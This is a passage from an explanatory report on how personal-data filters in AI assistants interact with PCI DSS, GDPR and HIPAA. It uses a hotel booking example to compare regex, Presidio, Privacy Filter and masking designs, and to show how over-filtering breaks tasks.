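In September 2025 PCI SSC published principles for AI in payment systems, grouped by what AI systems must be, should not be, should be and may be. The only "must" is that companies deploy and manage AI systems in compliance with the PCI requirements that already apply. This adds no new duty, but it means companies can't use a model's complexity as an excuse for not meeting existing ones. The rest of the document is guidance.

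According to that guidance, companies should not trust AI systems with unprotected sensitive data and should give them access to account data only when it is suitably protected. The Council accepts that an agent making payments for someone needs some form of card data, and suggests payment tokens or single-use card numbers, perhaps with a spending limit, a short lifetime or a restriction to one merchant. Where the agent doesn't need the full number, a truncated one may be enough. The Council also considers public-facing AI systems a valid use, given appropriate controls. All this points towards giving the assistant a safer form of the card number rather than filtering out all the data it could use to pay.

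The Council recommends that companies, where possible, log enough of the prompts and the model's reasoning to audit how an output came about, but this can conflict with the storage rules. If a prompt contains Brandt's card number, a complete log will store it, and the hotel must make that copy unreadable. If the prompt contains her security code, keeping it in the log after the bank has answered will break Requirement 3.3.1. To have useful logs and comply with the standard, the hotel must keep card details out of the prompts or remove them before it writes the log.

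The Council published longer guidance, *Security Considerations for AI Systems*, in October 2026. Malone calls it an information supplement in the Council's announcement, *Just Published*, and under PCI DSS such supplements do not replace or extend the standard. The guidance is also not mandatory, according to the press release in IT Business Net's *PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments* (2026).

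The PCI Security Standards Council wants explicit human approval for any action involving card data if the agent can read that data in clear text, according to *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026). If a hotel employee had to approve each $60 charge, the assistant would save little work. The Council also advises companies not to combine access to sensitive data, communication with outsiders and unrestricted input from untrusted sources in one AI system. A hotel chatbot that reads card numbers has all three, since anyone can type into it and it writes back. If a workflow needs all three, the Council recommends dividing the work among agents with different permissions. The hotel could avoid much of the problem by never giving the assistant a readable card number.

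### How outsourcing and tokenization reduce scope

A merchant such as a hotel can have a payment company collect card details, for example in a hosted form, so that its own systems never receive them. Many requirements then no longer apply to the hotel directly. It would still have to oversee the payment company, keep a breach-response plan and protect the web page that leads to the form, because an attacker who altered that page could send guests to a fake form.

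The Council therefore sets requirements even for merchants that outsource all their card handling. They can often use a short questionnaire called SAQ A, but PCI SSC's *Public Knowledge Base* (2026) confirms that it still requires outside vulnerability scans of their e-commerce pages. They must also confirm that their site is not susceptible to script attacks, according to PCI SSC's *FAQ Clarifies New SAQ A Eligibility Criteria for E-Commerce Merchants*. A chat window on a website is usually a script, so if the hotel puts one on the page that contains its payment form, it has to consider whether someone could use the chat software to attack the form.

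Tokenization can also take systems out of scope. If the booking system holds only a payment token, cannot turn it back into a card number and is properly isolated, the hotel has a good argument that PCI DSS does not apply to that system. The vault that links tokens to card numbers stays in scope, as does anything that can retrieve card numbers from it. A privacy filter that replaces Brandt's card number with [CARD_1] and later restores it is in scope for the same reason.

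Whether the model is in scope then depends on what it can do with the placeholder. Under the standard's test for isolated systems, the hotel must assume that an attacker controls the model. The model would clearly fail this test if it could call a tool that reveals the number behind [CARD_1]. If it could only request a fixed payment to this hotel, the card number would be much safer, though an assessor might still want evidence that the model cannot affect the payment system in other ways.

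How much outsourcing reduces a large merchant's compliance work now depends partly on its acquirer. Suppose a hotel chain needs a full Report on Compliance but has outsourced its checkout. It may want to argue that only the requirements in SAQ A apply to it. Under the version of FAQ 1331 announced in PCI SSC's *Update to FAQ 1331* (2025), it could limit itself to those requirements if its assessor agreed. The current text, PCI SSC's *Can SAQ eligibility criteria be used as a guide for determining applicability*, tells merchants not to use the questionnaires as a guide unless an organisation that accepts their compliance reports, such as an acquirer or card network, has explicitly reviewed and agreed to it.

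The best authority on the date of this change is PCI SSC's own bulletin, *Revised Update to FAQ 1331* (2026), which is dated 4 August. Reflectiz's *PCI Council Revises FAQ 1331* gives the same date, but GuidePoint Security's *Recent Update to FAQ Regarding SAQ Eligibility Criteria* gives 31 August 2026, and PCI SSC's *All FAQs* gives only the month. According to the bulletin, the earlier version could have led merchants to misinterpret who was responsible for what.

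Reflectiz expects the largest effect on merchants that had used the old version to set aside the requirements to control scripts that run on payment pages and to detect tampering with those pages. Reflectiz sells software for meeting both requirements, but the Council's text supports its main point. GuidePoint expects most merchants to need their acquirer's written approval. A hotel chain that wants to add a payment form to its assistant should ask its acquirer about this before counting on a smaller assessment.

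### GDPR: what the purpose requires

The type of data determines whether PCI DSS applies. Business need affects, for example, how long a merchant may keep a card number, but it never allows the hotel to keep a security code. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives purpose a much larger role. It covers nearly all information about an identifiable person, including Brandt's booking reference, surname and card number. It applies to the hotel if the hotel is in the EU or offers rooms to people there.

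Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires, a principle called data minimisation. Article 6 requires a legal basis for each use, such as the need to perform a contract with the person concerned. Brandt has a contract with the hotel and has asked to change it, so the hotel can look up her reference and email her a confirmation on that basis without asking for consent. That basis would not allow it to add her address to a marketing list.

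European judges read "necessary" strictly. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the French rail company SNCF Connect, which made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when buying a ticket. In reasoning close to the designer's deletion test, the court found that a title was not indispensable to a contract for a train journey, since the company could address its customers neutrally.

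Minimisation also applies to each place the hotel sends the data. If the model can change Brandt's booking with a placeholder, the hotel will find it hard to explain why an outside model provider needed the real reference. Pseudonymisation means replacing identifying details with substitutes that only someone with separately stored information can reverse. The GDPR mentions it as one suitable safeguard but does not require it in every case. A hotel could still argue that its model has to read references to correct guests' mistakes, provided it had a proper data-processing contract with the provider.

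The word "adequate" counts against over-filtering, because if a filter leaves only Brandt's surname, the hotel lacks adequate data to find her booking. A regulator is unlikely to pursue a hotel because its chatbot asked for a booking reference twice. But if the assistant opens another Ms Brandt's record and reads out the details, the hotel has disclosed a stranger's personal data, and the filter helped cause the breach.

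The GDPR has stricter rules for some types of data, including information about health and religion. A request for a wheelchair-accessible room probably counts as health information, so needing it to fulfil the contract is not enough by itself to justify using it. The hotel needs a further ground, such as Brandt's explicit consent, which it can ask her for. If a filter deleted the word "wheelchair", she would get the wrong room.

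### HIPAA: the minimum necessary and its exceptions

Suppose Brandt also uses an assistant run by an American medical clinic. The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers most healthcare providers and insurers, as well as contractors that handle patients' information for them. Its minimum-necessary rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to limit the information they use, disclose or request to what the purpose requires. Like the GDPR's rule, this limit depends on the purpose. The "reasonable efforts" standard lets the clinic choose its methods, such as a filter or a tool that gives the assistant only the appointment calendar.

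The minimum-necessary rule does not apply when someone discloses information to a healthcare provider for treatment, or when a provider requests information for that purpose. A doctor treating Brandt can ask another hospital for her records without justifying each item, since a missing allergy or prescription could harm her. The rule would not justify a filter that removed her medicines from a referral letter. It also does not apply to what the clinic tells Brandt about herself. If she asks the assistant what dose her doctor prescribed, the clinic has to check who she is, but the rule gives it no reason to mask the answer.

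The treatment exception's wording doesn't cover sending a patient's record to a company that runs language models, even for treatment, because the company is not a healthcare provider. The clinic needs a contract with that company, called a business associate agreement, and should limit what it sends. The exception also doesn't cover use within the clinic, which has to decide which roles need which information. It may give doctors the whole record if it can justify that. The clinic would find it much harder to justify giving Brandt's therapy notes to an assistant that only moves appointments.

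HIPAA also lists 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers and most exact dates. If a clinic removes all of them from its data, and does not know of any way that what remains could identify someone, the data counts as de-identified and the privacy rule no longer covers it. Researchers use this method to share patient data. The law does not require a clinic to remove these identifiers before it serves a patient, and a chat filter that removed them would leave the assistant unable to find Brandt's appointment.

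## Why filters remove identifiers that should get through

Neither PCI DSS nor the privacy laws require the hotel to keep a booking reference away from its own booking system, but a filter may remove it anyway. In Ms Brandt's case, the filter misclassified her reference as a phone number, which is a detection error. If the hotel had configured the filter to recognise and mask booking references, the removal would have been a policy error instead, with the same result for her.

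*PII-Bench* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests detection separately from the decision about what to keep. A model first finds the identifiers in a description of one or more people, then picks out the ones needed to answer a particular question. Even advanced language models had trouble with the second step, especially when the description covered several people, as a hotel chat does when Brandt adds Mr Osei to her room.

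### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detectors use regular expressions, or regexes, to find strings that fit a set pattern. Brandt's reference was caught by a pattern for phone numbers. Patterns for card numbers can be stricter. In Cisco's instructions for an email filter, a 15-digit American Express number must begin with 34 or 37 and, if it is punctuated, must be split into groups of four, six and five digits.

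The last digit of a card number is a check digit, which lets software test the number with a method called the Luhn algorithm. Suppose the hotel's gift shop gives an order the number 2026 1205 0048 3179, made up of the date and a serial number. Starting from the right, the filter doubles every second digit. The digits 7, 3, 4, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2 become 14, 6, 8, 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4. It adds up the individual digits of these results, so the 14 counts as 1 + 4:

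(1 + 4) + 6 + 8 + 0 + 0 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 29

Then it adds the digits it did not double:

9 + 1 + 8 + 0 + 5 + 2 + 6 + 0 = 31

The total is 60. Because 60 is a multiple of 10, the order number passes as a valid card number.

The Luhn algorithm catches any typing mistake that changes a single digit of a valid card number, but it is much worse at telling card numbers from other numbers. Whatever the first fifteen digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits makes the number pass, so about one random number in ten passes. Of 100,000 sixteen-digit order numbers, about 10,000 would look like valid card numbers. This is also true of orders numbered in sequence, because every run of ten numbers that differ only in the last digit contains one that passes.

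Checking the issuer's prefix eliminates many of these false matches. Visa numbers begin with 4 and Mastercard numbers with 51 to 55 or 2221 to 2720, which together cover a fifth of possible four-digit openings. If the order numbers are random, about 2,000 of the 10,000 would still be mistaken for card numbers, plus a few that match smaller card brands. The gift shop's number starts with 2026, so the check would clear it. But if all the shop's order numbers began with 4, the check would clear none of them.

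The filter can also check the words near a number. The rule in Microsoft's *Credit card number* assigns high confidence to a match only if there is supporting evidence within 300 characters of the number. That works well in a long document, but 300 characters is about fifty words, which is longer than many chat messages. If a guest writes "I paid for order 4026… by card", the word "card" is close enough to count as evidence that the order number is a credit card number.

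Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, classify a number by how the sentence describes it and ignore the checksum. Under their labelling guide, a number introduced as an order number is not a card number even if it passes the Luhn check, and a number introduced as a card number counts as one even if it fails. This rule suits an assistant that handles orders, but a regex cannot apply it, so the filter needs a model that can interpret the sentence.

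### Models that use the surrounding words

Names have no fixed format, so filters usually find them with named-entity recognition (NER), in which a trained model marks the names of people, places and organisations. These models also mark things that only look like names. *Hardening x402* (2026) tested a filter for a protocol that software agents use to make payments, and the name detector raised 21 false alarms on generic nouns, service names and identifier strings. The paper calls this the right kind of failure, because a false alarm only delays a payment while a leak is permanent. That argument holds only if a second attempt succeeds, but when Brandt retypes her reference, the filter removes it again.

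OpenAI Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, is a token classifier. Tokens here are words or pieces of words, not payment tokens. According to the model card (OpenAI, 2026), the model assigns each token a probability for each of 33 labels. One label means "not personal data". The other 32 cover eight categories of personal data. Each category has four labels, which mark the beginning, middle or end of an item, or an item that is only one token long. A last step chooses the most probable valid sequence of labels, and a sequence is invalid if, for example, an item has a middle without a beginning.

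One of the eight categories, "account_number", covers card numbers, bank accounts and any other account identifier. If the filter puts both Brandt's card number and her booking reference in this category, the hotel cannot use the label to remove one and keep the other. The hotel also cannot change the categories with a setting, because the filter would need further training.

OpenAI's launch example is a business email in which the filter replaces a project file number with [ACCOUNT_NUMBER] and the date of a product launch with [PRIVATE_DATE]. Replacing the date looks like a detection error even by OpenAI's definition, which covers only dates that identify a private person. If the filter treated Brandt's message the same way, the assistant would lose both her reference and her new arrival date.

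The model also depends heavily on clues next to a value. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic English sentences, it found 91.9% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came first, 57.4% when the phrase came afterwards and 31.8% when the number stood alone. It found 79.7% of account numbers without a clue, but 25% of the values it labelled as account numbers in that test were something else. Bare values are common in chat, because people answer "What is your booking reference?" with just the reference. If the hotel sends the filter only the newest message, the filter doesn't receive the assistant's question, which contains the clue.

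### Prompted language models

A company can also ask a general language model to find personal data. This is the most flexible kind of detector, since the hotel could correct a policy error by writing an instruction such as "leave booking references alone", without training anything. But models do not always follow such instructions. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of personal data exposed through links in text messages, had a model check 14,104 pieces of web data. The model flagged 1,958, of which human reviewers confirmed 148. Most of the false alarms came from public information such as company contact details, which the prompt had told the model to ignore. *PRvL* (2025) reports that some models insert redaction labels where the text contained no personal data.

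Telling the model about the setting can help a lot. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined tutoring chats that the data provider had already filtered. Of 4,648 messages with redactions, 64.87% had at least one redaction of something that wasn't personal data. Over 93% of the supposed phone numbers and over 99% of the supposed driving licence numbers were false alarms, because the chats were full of sums. The same filter had missed personal data in 201 other messages. Prompts that explained the mathematical setting reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.82, against 0.38 for Presidio, an open-source toolkit. Hotel chats have fewer sums but plenty of dates, prices and room numbers, so a similar prompt would probably help there.

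### Comparing regex, Presidio and hybrids

Presidio, which Microsoft originally developed, combines patterns, checksums and NER. In November 2026, Yashwant and colleagues compared it with a regex design and two hybrids on the 100 synthetic résumés described earlier. The first, called the hybrid, takes only people's names from Presidio and finds everything else with regex. The second, the fast hybrid, skips Presidio and calls the underlying name detector directly.

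| Design | Personal values caught | Business terms kept | Median time per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex | 88.9% | 100% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 100% | 37.59 ms |
| Hybrid | 100% | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| Fast hybrid | 100% | 100% | 13.48 ms |

Speed hardly matters here, because the language model that processes the résumé afterwards takes about nine seconds. The column for business terms is more unusual. It shows what share of the terms that should survive, such as skills and employers, are still present after filtering. This directly measures over-filtering, while recall alone would not reveal it.

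However, the 100% score came from a test in which none of the protected terms looked like a phone number. Each résumé had six, such as "forklift operation" and "Northwind Logistics". The regex design's phone pattern accepts ten-digit US numbers with or without punctuation, so it would probably have masked Brandt's reference. The researchers advise other teams to build their own list of terms that must survive. For the hotel, that list should contain real formats of booking references, order numbers and loyalty numbers.

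Some of the patterns avoid false alarms with a simple rule. The date-of-birth pattern removes a date only if it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth", so employment years stay in the résumé. A similar rule would keep Brandt's arrival date from being removed.

### Why Privacy Filter scores 97% on one test and 0.58 on another

OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter has an F1 score of 96% on PII-Masking-300k, a benchmark of synthetic texts, and 97.4% after corrections to the labels. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only when both are high. For the corrections, OpenAI had a language model review items that the filter had flagged but the dataset had not labelled. OpenAI then stopped counting about 10,000 of these items as errors, on the grounds that the dataset should have labelled them. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them, but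 because the review covered only flagged items, it could raise the filter's score and not lower it.

Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, got much lower scores. Their benchmark, published in June, has 200 documents, about half of them adapted from real ones, and compares 35 model entries. The team marked some items as mandatory, meaning that they are unsafe to share anywhere, such as a password. They marked others as contextual, because whether to remove them depends on the situation. Everything else is safe text. Their measure, R-Score, is roughly

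(mandatory items covered) ÷ (all mandatory items + penalties for half-covered contextual items + penalties for false alarms)

If a document has ten mandatory items and a filter hides nine of them, along with one word of safe text, it scores 9/11, or 0.82. If the filter instead wrongly hides all the text between two marked items, that mistake counts twice and the score falls to 9/12, or 0.75. Removing a contextual item completely or leaving it alone normally doesn't lower the score, but hiding only part of it does.

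Frontier language models that used file-editing tools had the best mean score, 0.71. Privacy Filter scored 0.58. The formula accounts for only a small part of the gap between that score and the filter's F1 of 97%. If the filter had the same precision and recall on RedactionBench as on the corrected PII-Masking-300k, its R-Score would be about 0.92 to 0.95.

Some of the difference also comes from the documents themselves. The median RedactionBench document has 108 annotations, compared with three for a sample in another dataset from Ai4Privacy, the maker of PII-Masking-300k. RedactionBench also includes code, computer logs and data files. Privacy Filter averaged 0.68 on ordinary-language documents but only 0.23 on logs.

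The two benchmarks also define the job differently. PII-Masking-300k scores a filter on finding items from a list of types, which OpenAI matched to Privacy Filter's own categories, while RedactionBench tests whether a filter can tell if an item is sensitive in that document. Lists of types can produce strange labels. In another Ai4Privacy dataset, Hsu and Berlin found the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" with the code labelled as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. When they relabelled the data and required evidence from the context, between 59% and 86% of the positive examples in five categories, including cards and passports, were positive only under the old labels. Two language models used as judges preferred the new labels in about 70% of sampled disagreements, so some of the old ones were defensible. A filter that scores well on such data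 has learned to remove unexplained codes, which booking references often resemble.

Other tests suggest that the hotel should not expect 97%. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found 46% precision and 84% recall on English customer-support text, the closest of these tests to a hotel chat. The scoring required exact boundaries, so some of the errors were items that the filter found but marked a character too short or too long. In Dutch primary-care notes, *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) found that OpenAI's filter removed 11.46% of the characters that were not personal data, compared with 0.29% for a Dutch model built for clinical text. The filter can also miss many names. In criminal case files, *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) found that it missed at least one name in 66.6% of cases, compared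 with 71.3% for Presidio.

### What people think a filter should remove

Brynjólfsson and colleagues also asked 85 people in the United States to redact the documents. Participants removed 89.4% of the mandatory items but only 47.7% of the contextual items, and they left 94.1% of the safe text in place. Some removed almost all of the contextual items, and others removed hardly any.

A fixed policy cannot satisfy both groups. Always removing contextual items goes against about 52% of the participants' decisions, and always keeping them goes against about 48%. Better detection would not help, because the participants disagreed about what to remove, not about what the text said.

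The participants had no task to complete, however, and the benchmark includes no user requests, so its documents are harder to judge than Brandt's chat. People might well disagree about a booking reference in a document they know nothing about, but most would probably keep it if they knew that a guest had just typed it to change her booking. A policy that considers the request could therefore settle many of these cases. Some would remain, such as whether the hotel should keep a guest's home address visible to staff who might need it later.

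### Adjusting the threshold

Many detectors give each finding a confidence score, and a company can choose how high the score must be before the filter acts. Presidio's default threshold is 0, according to Microsoft's documentation, and Yashwant and colleagues raised it to 0.4. A higher threshold can reduce false alarms on names, whose scores vary, but it does not help with an order number that begins with 4 and passes the Luhn check. Presidio by default gives such a number the maximum score of 1.0, regardless of the words around it, so the hotel would have to lower the score Presidio gives a valid checksum. *Hardening x402* also found that its threshold affected only the detection of names.

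Hsu and Berlin chose their thresholds using 100,000 real chatbot conversations. For each detector and each type of identifier, they took the lowest threshold that wrongly flagged that type in no more than 0.1% of conversations. With twelve types, up to 1.2% of conversations could contain a false alarm. Keeping false alarms this low greatly reduced some detectors' recall. On the Ai4Privacy data with the new labels, Hsu and Berlin's model caught 97.6% of card numbers, while two larger models caught 68.5% and 56.8%.

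These conversations were general chats with an AI, and the researchers warn that other traffic may need new thresholds. The hotel should test the filter on its own messages, where ten-digit references may be far more common than phone numbers.

Changing the threshold can't correct a policy error. If the hotel has configured the filter to mask booking references, the filter gives the clearest references the highest scores, so raising the threshold would let the doubtful ones through first.

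### Spoken identifiers

A guest who calls the hotel may read out her phone number as "two six eight, seven two two". A pattern that looks for digits misses this number unless other software converts the words to numerals. She may also spell her email address with words such as "Charlie" and "Oscar", which a name detector may mistake for people's names.

OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on digits written as words and on the phonetic alphabet. With digits written as words, precision was 71.5% and recall 67.4%. With the phonetic alphabet, precision fell to 27.3%, so nearly three-quarters of the filter's flags were wrong. OpenAI attributes this to the alphabet's many name-like words. If a filter made the same mistake when a caller spelled out a booking reference, it would leave gaps in the reference.

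These were synthetic sentences, 156 with digit words and 115 with the phonetic alphabet. Real transcripts also contain recognition mistakes. If the transcription software mishears one digit of a card number, the number fails the Luhn check, and a filter that requires a valid checksum lets it through with the other fifteen digits correct. Better test material is starting to appear. *DialogPII* (Roller, Czehmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a multilingual dataset of synthetic dialogue transcripts for detecting personal information.

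### Uneven errors across names and languages

Privacy Filter detects email addresses much better than names. On the English customer-support text, Uppala measured an F1 of 0.98 for email addresses but 0.39 for names and 0.30 for postal addresses. OpenAI warns that the model may miss uncommon names and names that follow regional conventions, so it would protect some guests' privacy less than others'.

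Accuracy also varies by language, though the results conflict. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, precision ranged from 93.5% in Portuguese to 72.0% in Hausa, so Hausa speakers would lose more harmless text. Russian had a high F1 of 0.895. But Uppala got an F1 of only 0.03 on names in Ukrainian and 0.04 in Farsi, against 0.40 in English. Those names came from general text, not private messages, and Privacy Filter is supposed to leave public figures alone. That may explain why even the English score was low, but not why the Ukrainian and Farsi scores were so much lower.

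Hsu and Berlin's model found all the card, social security and tax numbers in the English examples where the old and new labels agreed, but only about 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu. Other models gave some identifiers the wrong type. In a German sentence asking for a number to pay diploma fees, one model labelled the card number as a tax number and another labelled it as a phone number. A hotel that blocks tax numbers but allows phone numbers would block that card number if it used the first model and let it through if it used the second.

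Most of these figures come from synthetic or templated text. *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark in 25 languages, argues that earlier benchmarks give companies little evidence about how detectors behave in multilingual use. A hotel with guests from many countries would need to measure false alarms separately for each language. If most messages are in English, the average false-alarm rate could be low even when the filter regularly removes booking references from messages in Hausa.

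## Blocking and masking

Blocking and masking both stop an identifier from going further, but blocking also stops the rest of the message. The model then receives neither Ms Brandt's card number nor her request to arrive a week later. Masking removes only the identifiers, so the model can tell what she wants but not which booking she means.

Amazon Bedrock lets a company choose Block or Mask for each type of identifier, with separate choices for prompts and replies. A third setting detects identifiers without changing anything. In Block mode, the user gets a message that the company wrote in advance. Mask mode replaces the value with the name of its type, such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}. Agno, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a filter that raises an error by default when it finds an identifier, but developers can have it replace the value with asterisks instead.

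### Brandt's message under four settings

Suppose the hotel uses Bedrock, and the filter again takes her booking reference for a phone number.

| Setting | What the model receives | What happens to Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| Block all identifiers | Nothing | She gets the standard refusal whenever she includes her name, email address or reference |
| Block card details only | Nothing at first, then her request once she leaves the card details out | The assistant can change her dates, but she needs another way to pay the $60 |
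| Mask all identifiers | Her new date and a row of labels | The assistant keeps asking for her reference |
| Mask card details only | Everything except the card details | The assistant can change her dates, but she needs another way to pay the $60 |

The second and fourth settings have the same result, although blocking makes the guest type her message twice. If the task needs a value, blocking and masking both break it. If it doesn't, masking may not inconvenience the guest at all, but she still has to retype her message after a block.

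Brandt can't tell from a standard refusal which part of her message triggered it. Bedrock can return the matched text to the hotel's software, which could then ask her to resend the message without her card number. Bedrock's result contains the original card number, so the hotel has to keep it out of its logs.

Blocking also makes detection errors more harmful. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless strings, and a typical message contains five such strings. Masking damages 2% of the strings, but blocking rejects almost 10% of the messages (1 − 0.98⁵) if the errors are independent. Long messages are the most likely to be rejected, and they often come from guests who have tried to include everything the hotel might need. If the chat software sends the whole conversation to the model at every turn and leaves the rejected message in the history, the filter may reject each new message because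 of the old one.

Blocking replies can also hide a completed transaction from the customer. Bedrock's filter does not check tool calls, so the assistant could change the booking, charge the $60 and then write a confirmation that includes Brandt's name and reference. If the hotel blocks identifiers in replies, Brandt would see a refusal instead. She would reasonably conclude that the change had failed and try again.

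### The repeated-request loop

When the hotel masks everything, the model receives a request from {NAME} to move booking {PHONE} to a new date, so it asks for a booking reference. Brandt's screen still shows the message as she typed it, so she assumes the assistant overlooked the number and sends it again. Both are responding sensibly to what they can see, so the loop can continue until she gives up.

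Brandt's second attempt may go worse than her first. She will probably send only the number, and AWS advises against giving its detector single words or short phrases. Ten digits could be a phone number, a US bank account number or a UK taxpayer reference, all of which are on Bedrock's list of types. The label could therefore change between attempts, and the assistant might tell her that she has sent her bank details by mistake.

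The closest experiment to this loop is in *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested small language models on retail and booking tasks with simulated customers. Before each customer's reply reached the agent, software replaced some of its sentences with "[inaudible]". The simulated customer still had its own full messages and, like Brandt, did not know what the agent had missed. In the retail tasks, when an identifier was removed this way, a trained agent asked for it again in 76% of cases and recovered the identifier in 94% of those cases.

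Asking again worked because the software chose sentences at random. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − pⁿ

With p = 0.4, the highest rate in the experiment, at least one of two attempts succeeds 84% of the time. A filter that removes every ten-digit number has p = 1, so the chance of success is zero no matter how many times Brandt types her reference. The experiment shows that an agent can notice a missing identifier and ask for it, but asking doesn't help if the filter removes the identifier every time.

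Better instructions to the model won't help much either. In the booking tasks, Bao and colleagues told agents that the customer's reply might be incomplete. The agents asked questions five times as often after a masked turn, but their success rate changed by less than two percentage points in either direction. Under the heaviest masking, the trained retail agent lost 12.7 points, only about one of which was due to lost identifiers. Missing requirements seem harder to notice than a missing order number, which leaves an obvious gap in the lookup. The models were small and the masking removed whole sentences, so the exact figures may not apply to a hotel's assistant.

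The hotel can end the loop with ordinary software that counts failed requests. If a second answer to the same question arrives as a label, the assistant should stop asking, explain that the chat cannot accept the number and offer another way to complete the booking. Otherwise, some guests will find their own way around the filter. Brandt might complete her booking by writing the digits as words, which many patterns miss, and so learn how to get a card number past the filter.

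### Partial masks and different readers

Full masking hides the whole value, while partial masking leaves some characters visible, as in "the Visa card ending in 4417". Bedrock can hide even those characters, because it recognises a card number from its last four digits alone. If the hotel masks card numbers in replies and the assistant asks Brandt which of two saved cards to use, the same label could replace both numbers.

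How much a partial mask hides depends on which digits it leaves visible. If it shows the first six and last four digits of a sixteen-digit card number, as PCI DSS allows, the six hidden digits have a million possible combinations. Only a tenth of those pass the Luhn check, so 100,000 possible card numbers remain. If the first eight and last four digits are visible, 1,000 remain. If only the last four are visible, up to 100 billion remain.

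The form of a full mask also affects what the model can infer. A model that sees a label such as {EMAIL} can tell that the guest has given an email address. Agno instead turns joe@example.com into a row of asterisks, so the model can't tell whether to ask for an email address or a phone number.

Designers also have to decide which copies of a message to mask, because the model, the guest's screen, the employee's screen and the log can each hold a different version. Bedrock has separate settings for prompts and replies, so the hotel could allow booking references in prompts and mask them in replies. The assistant could then find Brandt's booking without displaying her reference to someone looking over her shoulder. Neither setting changes the log of model requests, for which AWS directs customers to a separate masking feature in CloudWatch, its monitoring service.

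### Masking an agent's view of the screen

Some agents do tasks by looking at screenshots and tapping buttons. *GUIGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the study that introduced GUIGuard-Bench, measured how masking affects these agents. Before each screenshot was sent to the cloud, the model Qwen3-VL searched it for private information, which software then covered with black boxes. Gemini 3 Pro planned the next step from the masked image, and a third model carried it out. The tasks came from MobileWorld, a test of phone agents.

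| What the boxes covered | Share of information masked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 55.6% |
| High-risk information | 3.0% | 41.6% |
| High- and medium-risk information | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| All private information | 48.0% | 3.3% |
| All private information except what the task needed | 25.5% | 8.1% |

High-risk information included names, phone numbers and card numbers. Medium-risk information included calendars, chats, shopping carts and order histories. Masking the medium-risk information reduced task completion the most, probably because so many phone tasks require reading or changing it. If a company masks only obvious identifiers, its assistant may fail a moderate share of tasks. If the company also masks anything that reveals a person's habits, the assistant may fail most of the rest.

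In the last row, leaving the necessary information visible should have brought success back close to 55.6%, but it reached only 8.1%. Wang and colleagues mainly blame the detector, which had to infer what the task needed. In their benchmark, the best commercial models almost always detected whether a screenshot contained anything private, but models typically found only 50–70% of the individual items. When a model also had to copy the text exactly and get its risk level, category and necessity right, the best score was 13.3% on Android and 1.4% on desktop computers. Telling the model what the agent was trying to do made its judgements of necessity much more accurate, while showing it earlier screenshots hardly helped. A filter that doesn't know the guest's request therefore lacks the most useful information for judging what the task needs.

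Two other features of the test make its figures too pessimistic for a hotel chat. First, black boxes make buttons harder to find, which doesn't affect a text assistant. In a separate test on Android screenshots, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right place to tap 97.9% of the time without masking and 77.5% with it. Second, phone tasks take many steps, so errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a twenty-step task only 36% of the time, if the errors are independent and it can't recover from them. This also helps to explain why Gemini 3 Pro's plans scored 3.35 out of 4 for similarity to its plans without masking when a judge compared them one step at a time. Changing Brandt's dates takes only a few tool calls, but masking the reference alone is enough to prevent the change if any of those calls needs it.

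The researchers also ran masking experiments on AndroidWorld, another phone test, but describe the results without giving success rates. Masking the necessary information almost always made the agents fail, and leaving it visible helped only in part. The agents succeeded in most cases when the researchers replaced it with made-up values and masked all other private information. For example, "Bob" became "Alice" in both the instruction and the screenshot, so the agent could still match the two.

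A made-up value works when the agent only has to recognise the same thing in two places. A made-up booking reference would not find Brandt's booking, because the hotel's records do not contain it. Software would have to restore the real reference before the search. Replacement also hid less than black boxes did in GUIGuard-Bench. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to recover private information from the protected screenshots, black boxes protected 93.4% of the items and replacement 81.2%. Most of the information that the black boxes failed to hide was text that the human annotators had not marked.

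### Tasks that drop out of the test

A study can understate how much redaction interferes with tasks if it leaves out the tasks that redaction breaks. In *Ghost Tool Calls*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested privacy controls for agents that save time by calling tools before they know whether they will need the results. They examined whether an outsider who saw those calls could infer something sensitive about the user, such as a plan to break a lease. For one comparison, they imported 86 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks built for security research, but used only the 66 that the agent could complete under every control.

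Most of the 20 missing tasks were travel and banking requests with many details to fill in. The agent couldn't complete required fields in these tasks because of either redaction or a rule that allowed only read-only tools. The paper doesn't separate the two causes, so the 20 are not a failure rate for redaction. But travel and banking depend most on exact identifiers, and Brandt's request could easily have been among the missing tasks. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining 66 show a best case. With controls that rewrote sensitive details but kept each field in a valid format, the agent could still complete the tasks that redaction broke.

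Redaction did not even reduce how often the attacker identified the sensitive subject. On the 66 tasks, the attacker succeeded in 75% of the relevant cases with no control, and in 85% when software removed personal data from free text before each call. In a larger test, the difference between the two was too small to distinguish from chance. The redactor checked ordinary text but not the structured fields of the tool calls, so a search about ending a tenancy still revealed its subject. The attacker was trying to identify topics, so these results don't show whether masking hides card numbers. But a filter can make tasks fail without protecting against the risk a company is worried about.

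### Reading tasks need fewer identifiers

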